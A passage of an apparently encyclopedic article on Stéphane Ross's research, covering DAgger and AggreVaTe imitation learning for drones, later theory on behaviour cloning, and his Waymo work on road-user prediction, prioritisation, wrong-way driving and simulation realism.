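| Human pilot | over 220 m, avoiding every tree | about 80 m per failure |

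The forest drone was a newer model with a sharper camera, which probably helped it see thin trees. In the forest, the controller got slightly worse after the second round, then improved markedly after the third.

In the park, 31.7 percent of failures involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see, sometimes even for the pilot. Another 29.3 percent came from the camera's narrow field of view. When the drone turned away from a tree, the tree left the image. If the turn brought another tree into view, the drone might swerve back and hit the first one sideways. The controller had no memory of earlier images apart from its record of recent commands, so more labels of the same kind could not fully solve the problem. Ross and his co-authors suggested adding a small memory or using a wider lens.

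The team reported that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres, but it flew about two-thirds of that distance during training. The final flights averaged 40 to 50 metres per failure, which implies only about 16 failures in the park and 10 in the forest, so the averages are rough. Later controllers also had more data than earlier ones. To isolate the effect of DAgger, the team would have had to compare them with a controller trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstration data, which it did not do.

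In a separate, slightly denser part of the park, the drone flew 100 metres without crashing and stopped only at the limit of its radio link. However, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016) describes the method as able to handle only minor differences between training and use. *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014) addressed a different weakness, the controller's short-sightedness. In that system, the drone estimates depth from its single camera, compares a set of possible paths and follows the best one.

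### The thesis and Microsoft Research

Ross defended his thesis on 3 June 2013 before a committee of Bagnell, Gordon, Christopher Atkeson and, from Microsoft Research, John Langford. The Robotics Institute published the thesis that month as technical report CMU-RI-TR-13-24. It treats the games, the drone, the helicopter, the scenes and the lists as applications of one method. Ross's earlier proposal had also included system identification for partially observable domains, which would have connected the thesis to his work in Quebec, but the defence abstract does not mention it.

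Ross also worked with Langford outside the committee. His profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, lists a machine learning research internship at Microsoft Research, without details. *Normalized Online Learning* (Ross, Mineiro and Langford, 2013) probably came out of it. *Vowpal Wabbit, version 7.0*, a post on Langford's blog about his group's open-source learning software, reports that "Stephane visited us this summer" and that they made the default update rule independent of units. The 2013 paper presents update rules of this kind and cites a 2012 version of the software for the code. The subject and people match closely, but the post does not give a surname or call the visit an internship, and the paper lists Ross at Carnegie Mellon.

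The paper presents a learning rule that works the same whatever units its inputs are in. Suppose a program that uses ordinary gradient descent to predict house prices receives the area of the land in square feet instead of acres, which makes the number 43,560 times larger. The correction to a weight is proportional to the input, and the program multiplies the weight by the input again to make its prediction. The same learning rate therefore has an effect 43,560² times as large, or nearly two billion times. The new rule tracks the largest value of each input so far and scales the corrections to match. In experiments, it made little difference on data that had already been rescaled and a large difference on data that had not.

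Version 7.0 also included a DAgger option for predicting sequences. Ross and Langford continued in this direction with Hal Daumé in *Efficient programmable learning to search* (2014). The CSAuthors page *Stéphane Ross* lists this paper and a 2016 successor.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of mistakes

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. This can fail badly when a car is driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off at once may therefore disagree with the expert less often than one that stays on the road but steers imperfectly.

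AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which Ross and Bagnell presented in 2014, estimates the cost of each action. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action. The expert then takes over and finishes the run, and the algorithm records the total cost from that moment on. The cost might be 500 if the car goes over the cliff and 2 if it brakes a little late. The next policy learns from many such runs to choose actions with a low expected cost, and as in DAgger, it trains on the data from every round.

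The guarantee resembles DAgger's, but has no separate factor u for the most damage a single mistake can do. The error now measures how much the expected cost of the learner's choices exceeds that of the best actions, so serious mistakes already count for more.

This information takes a lot of effort to collect, since a whole run may yield only one example, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggested training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. They also described a case in which AggreVaTe fails, where the expert takes a short road between two cliffs but the learner can drive safely only on a longer one. Because the costs are recorded with the expert doing the rest of the driving, they favour the short road, and the learner eventually falls off. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. It also extends the approach to reinforcement learning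 by recording the cost when the learner, not the expert, finishes the run.

### Is interaction necessary?

According to the thesis abstract, Ross proved that "without interaction, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general", though the abstract does not give the conditions. The 2014 paper makes a narrower claim, that supervised learning without interaction cannot achieve a bound like AggreVaTe's, which grows only linearly with T and the learner's error. Ross's analyses in this period are "agnostic", meaning they allow for the possibility that no available policy can copy the expert exactly. If none can, the learned policy will keep making mistakes, and, as in the kart game, recordings of good driving contain few recoveries to learn from.

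Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied what happens if the learner *can* match the expert. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains a policy to give high probability to the expert's actions and is already standard in practice. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

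lost reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest possible total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. With R = 1,000, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 14. If each of T decisions can earn up to 1, then R is T, and a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations. The older analysis would require four times as many.

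The proof concerns whole runs rather than single decisions. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the two are in the same situations. So the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in its own run equals the chance that an expert's run contains a situation where the learner would have acted differently. Recordings alone are enough to estimate that chance. The T²ε bound remains correct, but it is based on an average error per decision, so it has to allow for up to T chances to go wrong.

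Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states and two actions in which no learner can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the expert and the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss. So for policies of this kind, interaction does not in general improve how the amount of data needed grows with T.

Three assumptions matter here. The most important is that the policy class contains the expert. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of decisions, a term proportional to T²ε can return for ordinary behaviour cloning. Ross's theory allows for such disagreement, and his experiments almost certainly involved it, since a weighted sum of image features is unlikely to reproduce a human pilot exactly. The second assumption is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for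 each step, behaviour cloning again needs data that grow with T², and DAgger can do better when mistakes are easy to correct. This assumption is mild because nearly all practical systems share parameters. The third is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, the data may have to grow with T² in the worst case, with or without interaction.

Foster and colleagues found tasks where interaction helps a great deal even when the class contains the expert. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. They called these examples somewhat contrived. In their own experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, behaviour cloning did no worse as the runs got longer. The imitator had the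 same neural network design as the expert, so the main assumption held by construction.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are also a problem because a learner will almost never match the expert's number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), by Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, showed that the learner's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps small disturbances. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. It does not rule out policies that use memory or substantial randomness, or data in which the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out, so interaction is one of several remedies.

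Language models face a related mismatch. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *on-policy distillation*, a small model writes text and a larger one scores every token, which trains the small model on the situations its own choices create. Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The small model may be unable to reproduce the large one, so the assumption that the class contains the expert is again doubtful. But the large model can score tokens as often as needed, which removes much of the difficulty Ross's pilot had.

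Robotics researchers often use the same approach to avoid relying on a human. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), Ziwen Zhuang and colleagues first trained policies in simulation with direct information about the obstacles. They then used DAgger, with those policies as the experts, to train a single policy that detects obstacles only through the robot's depth camera. Foster and colleagues list the paper among the practical successes of online imitation. University of Washington lecture slides from 2026 still use DAgger as the main example of interactive imitation learning.

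## Google and Waymo: predicting and simulating road users

After Carnegie Mellon, Ross worked on self-driving cars. His main subject was *behaviour prediction*, or forecasting what other road users will do.

### Roles and dates

The earliest dated record of Ross at Google is a patent application from 2 October 2014, which became *Predicting trajectories of objects based on contextual information* (Ferguson, Silver and colleagues, 2016). Ross is one of its five inventors. He defended his thesis in June 2013, so he probably joined Google between those dates.

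The Org lists Ross as a staff software engineer and technical lead for behaviour prediction at Google, then as area lead for behaviour prediction in autonomous vehicles. His latest listed post is senior staff software engineer and technical lead for simulation realism at Waymo, "since December 2016". That is probably when his employer changed from Google to Waymo, rather than when he moved from prediction to simulation. Waymo became a separate division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that month, according to DeepAI's profile of Sacha Arnoud, a Waymo engineering director, and Ross was still working on prediction well after that. In November 2018 Waymo applied for a prediction patent with him as an inventor, and his 2019 paper is on a closely related problem.

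The only source for the job titles is an undated profile on The Org. No first-hand source confirms them or his position in 2026. There is no known homepage, talk or interview from his Google and Waymo years, and no known public statement by him on AI safety, alignment or regulation.

Patents are the main public record of Ross's work in industry, since the CSAuthors page *Stéphane Ross* lists only one paper after 2016. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks US inventors, lists 31 patents under his name, granted between 2016 and September 2025. They share only 15 titles, because a company can obtain several patents from one description. Eight of the patents concern ranking road users by importance. Others cover emergency vehicles, trains and whether a driver will yield, but none of the titles mentions simulation. The patents describe what he and his colleagues invented, but they don't show whether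 the cars use it. The three discussed below report no test results.

### Predicting from context

A self-driving car detects the objects around it, predicts where they might go and then plans its own path. The planner needs these predictions because a gap that is empty now may be full by the time the self-driving car reaches it. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 11 metres a second. The planner also needs more than one forecast for each road user. A car waiting to merge may yield or pull out, and whether to brake depends on how likely each is.

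The 2014 invention makes these forecasts from a detailed map and clues in the scene. When another car approaches a stop sign, for example, the system tracks it briefly to find its speed and heading, then lists what the car could do next: turn right, go straight on, turn left or reverse. It uses the map and the laws of motion to shorten the list. A car in a turn-only lane should turn, and one moving forwards at 25 miles per hour cannot instantly go backwards. The system can also add actions based on context, such as using the oncoming lane when someone is directing traffic around roadworks.

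For each remaining action, the system generates one or more trajectories, each a series of positions, headings and speeds. It generates two for going straight, one that stops at the sign and one that continues past it without stopping. A classifier trained on recordings of road users estimates how likely each trajectory is, using clues such as turn signals, brake lights and the weather. The system updates these estimates several times a second.

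Ferguson and colleagues gave illustrative likelihoods, which do not add up to 100 percent, for a car that has not signalled. Turning right, going straight and turning left after a stop are each given 20 percent, running the stop sign 10 percent and reversing 1 percent. With a threshold of 15 percent, the system drops the last two. It would often keep only the most likely trajectory, but when the other car may cross the self-driving car's path, it keeps every trajectory that also meets a second threshold. If that threshold is 20 percent, the planner has to avoid all three remaining trajectories.

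A threshold of 30 percent would eliminate every trajectory, although the other car is certain to do something. The system then compares where the trajectories put the other car at the same moment. At one point in the example, going straight, turning left and running the sign all put it within 5.5 metres of the same place. Their likelihoods add up to 50 percent, so the system keeps all three. The system can also keep an unlikely trajectory because it comes close to the self-driving car's planned path, as the right turn does a moment later.

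US 9,914,452, granted in March 2018, has the same title and inventors as the 2016 patent, whose first claim relies on the status of the road user itself, such as its turn signal. The first claim of the 2018 patent, as reproduced by the patent data company RPX, instead uses information about a second object to predict what the first will do. For instance, a cyclist may swerve around a car parked in the bike lane.

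### Trajectories as images

Like Ross's drone controller, many prediction systems relied on large numbers of hand-designed features. In *Trajectory representation in behavior prediction systems* (Refaat and Ross, 2020), Ross and his Waymo colleague Khaled Refaat turned trajectories into stacks of image-like grids. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used on images, can learn from these grids directly. Waymo received US patent 10,739,777 for the invention in August 2020.

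Each grid, or *channel*, shows the same area from above. One channel records when the road user was in each square, and others record its speed, acceleration and heading there. The application gives an example that runs from three seconds in the past to two seconds into one possible future:

| Time (seconds) | Square (east, north) | Speed (mph) | Heading (clockwise from north) |
|---|---|---|---|
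| −3 | (−3, −2) | 45 | 45° |
| −2 | (−2, −1) | 47 | 45° |
| −1 | (−1, 0) | 51 | 90° |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 49 | 90° |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 49 | 90° |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 49 | 90° |

For the first row, the system uses the square three columns west and two rows south of the centre. It writes −3 there in the time channel, 45 in the speed channel and 45 in the heading channel. Squares that the car never enters get a default value such as 0. The numbers illustrate the format but aren't realistic, because a car at 45 miles per hour covers 66 feet in a second and the application suggests squares 5 feet wide.

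Further channels can show the road layout and everyone's current position. All the other road users share one extra set of time and motion channels, so whether there are two of them or fifty, the input stays the same size, which the network requires. But if two cars pass through the same square at different times, the system may keep only the later one.

Engineers can design the network's last layer to output the probability that the road user will be in each square at a chosen time, that it will follow the candidate trajectory, or that it will make a decision such as yielding, changing lanes or braking. Recordings show what each road user did next, so they can supply the training labels without the human expert that DAgger often needs.

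Waymo researchers other than Ross later developed VectorNet, which uses a more efficient format that represents roads and trajectories as sets of connected lines. Waymo (2020) reported that VectorNet predicted trajectories up to 18 percent better than ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. It had 29 percent as many parameters and, with 50 road users in a scene, needed 20 percent of the computation.

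### Which road users matter most

Accurate prediction takes computing time. Suppose forecasting one road user accurately takes 5 milliseconds and the car updates its plan every tenth of a second. It can then forecast only 20 road users per update, which is too few for a street with 60. Choosing the nearest 20 is quick but unreliable, because a parked car alongside usually matters less than a fast one approaching from a side street.

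*Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), with Refaat as first author and Ross as a co-author, presents a system that learns this ranking from the planner's own behaviour. The team ran the planner in simulation on recorded drives, where there was time to use the accurate but slow models on every road user. They logged what caused the planner's actions and used these records to score each road user's importance. The team then trained a faster model to rank road users by these scores. It combined features learned by a convolutional network with features that engineers had designed to capture knowledge of driving.

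As in DAgger's Mario experiment, a planning program supplies the labels automatically. But the scores measure influence on the planner rather than danger, so if the planner doesn't respond to a hazard, the ranking model will learn to rank that hazard low. The team also tested the system on real self-driving cars, which is stronger evidence of practical use than the patents.

*RDAR* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, groups this work with leave-one-out methods, which remove one part of the input at a time and check how the output changes. These methods can miss road users whose effects overlap. If two cars block the same gap, removing either one leaves the plan unchanged, so both may appear unimportant.

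### Driving the wrong way

The 2014 invention could discard illegal actions, such as turning the wrong way down a one-way road. This keeps the list of trajectories short but leaves the car unprepared for a driver or cyclist who goes the wrong way. In *Wrong-way driving modeling*, Ding, Ross and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how likely wrong-way travel is. Waymo received US patent 12,412,471 for this work in September 2025.

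Wrong-way driving is rare, so the first task is to find examples in recorded drives. The map divides each lane into short segments, perhaps 12 metres long, each with a direction of travel. For each recorded trajectory, the labelling program collects nearby segments as candidates for wrong-way driving. It also collects segments from a wider area as candidates for normal driving, and a segment can be in both sets.

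The program then calculates how badly each candidate fits. One part of this cost is the average distance between the trajectory and the segment. The other depends on direction:

heading term = 2 − cos(difference in heading)

This is 1 when the directions match and 3 when they are opposite. For wrong-way candidates, the program first reverses the lane's direction. The candidate with the lowest cost determines the label.

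If a cyclist rides south, one metre from the centre of a northbound lane and four metres from the centre of the southbound one, the wrong-way candidate for the northbound lane is the best match because it is close and its reversed direction matches the cyclist's. The normal candidate for that lane is just as close but points the opposite way, while the southbound lane points the right way but is farther off. The program therefore labels the ride as wrong-way. Without the normal candidates, it would have to match every trajectory to a wrong-way lane, including those of people riding correctly.

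Engineers use these labels to train a decision tree or a neural network, and can train separate models for cyclists and vehicles. In the car, the model estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the road user is to be travelling the wrong way in each nearby lane. The system discards values below a threshold, for which the inventors suggested 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and passes the rest to the car's other systems. The planner can then add constraints to the car's path. With a threshold of 0.05, a 10 percent chance of wrong-way driving would reach the planner, whereas the 15 percent threshold in the stop-sign example would have removed it.

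### Realistic simulation

According to The Org, Ross leads the development of machine learning for realistic simulations, which Waymo uses to evaluate and train its driving software. His role in specific Waymo systems is not public, and the sources below do not name him.

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive, but this stops working when the new software behaves differently from the original car. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will not react and may drive through it. Simulated road users therefore have to respond as people would. If they always yield, unsafe software may pass the test, and if they are too aggressive, Waymo may reject good software or train it to be too cautious.

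Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge is a public competition that offers one way to measure realism. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 different futures for it, in which road users must interact consistently. The score depends on how likely the recorded behaviour is under the distribution of those futures, based on motion, interactions and whether road users stay on the road. If a driver pulled out in the recording, a model in which the driver pulls out in 8 of the 32 futures gives that choice a probability of about 25 percent. A model in which the driver always waits scores worse, even if most drivers would have waited.

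Simulation also brings back the problem of compounding errors, because each simulated movement becomes part of the input for the next. An ordinary forecast starts afresh from sensor data.

The images have to be realistic as well. Some methods reconstruct a scene from recorded sensor data, but Waymo (2026) reported that these break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the recording lacks the necessary views. Its fully learned Waymo World Model generates the scene instead, and stays realistic and consistent on new routes. Engineers can also use it to change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
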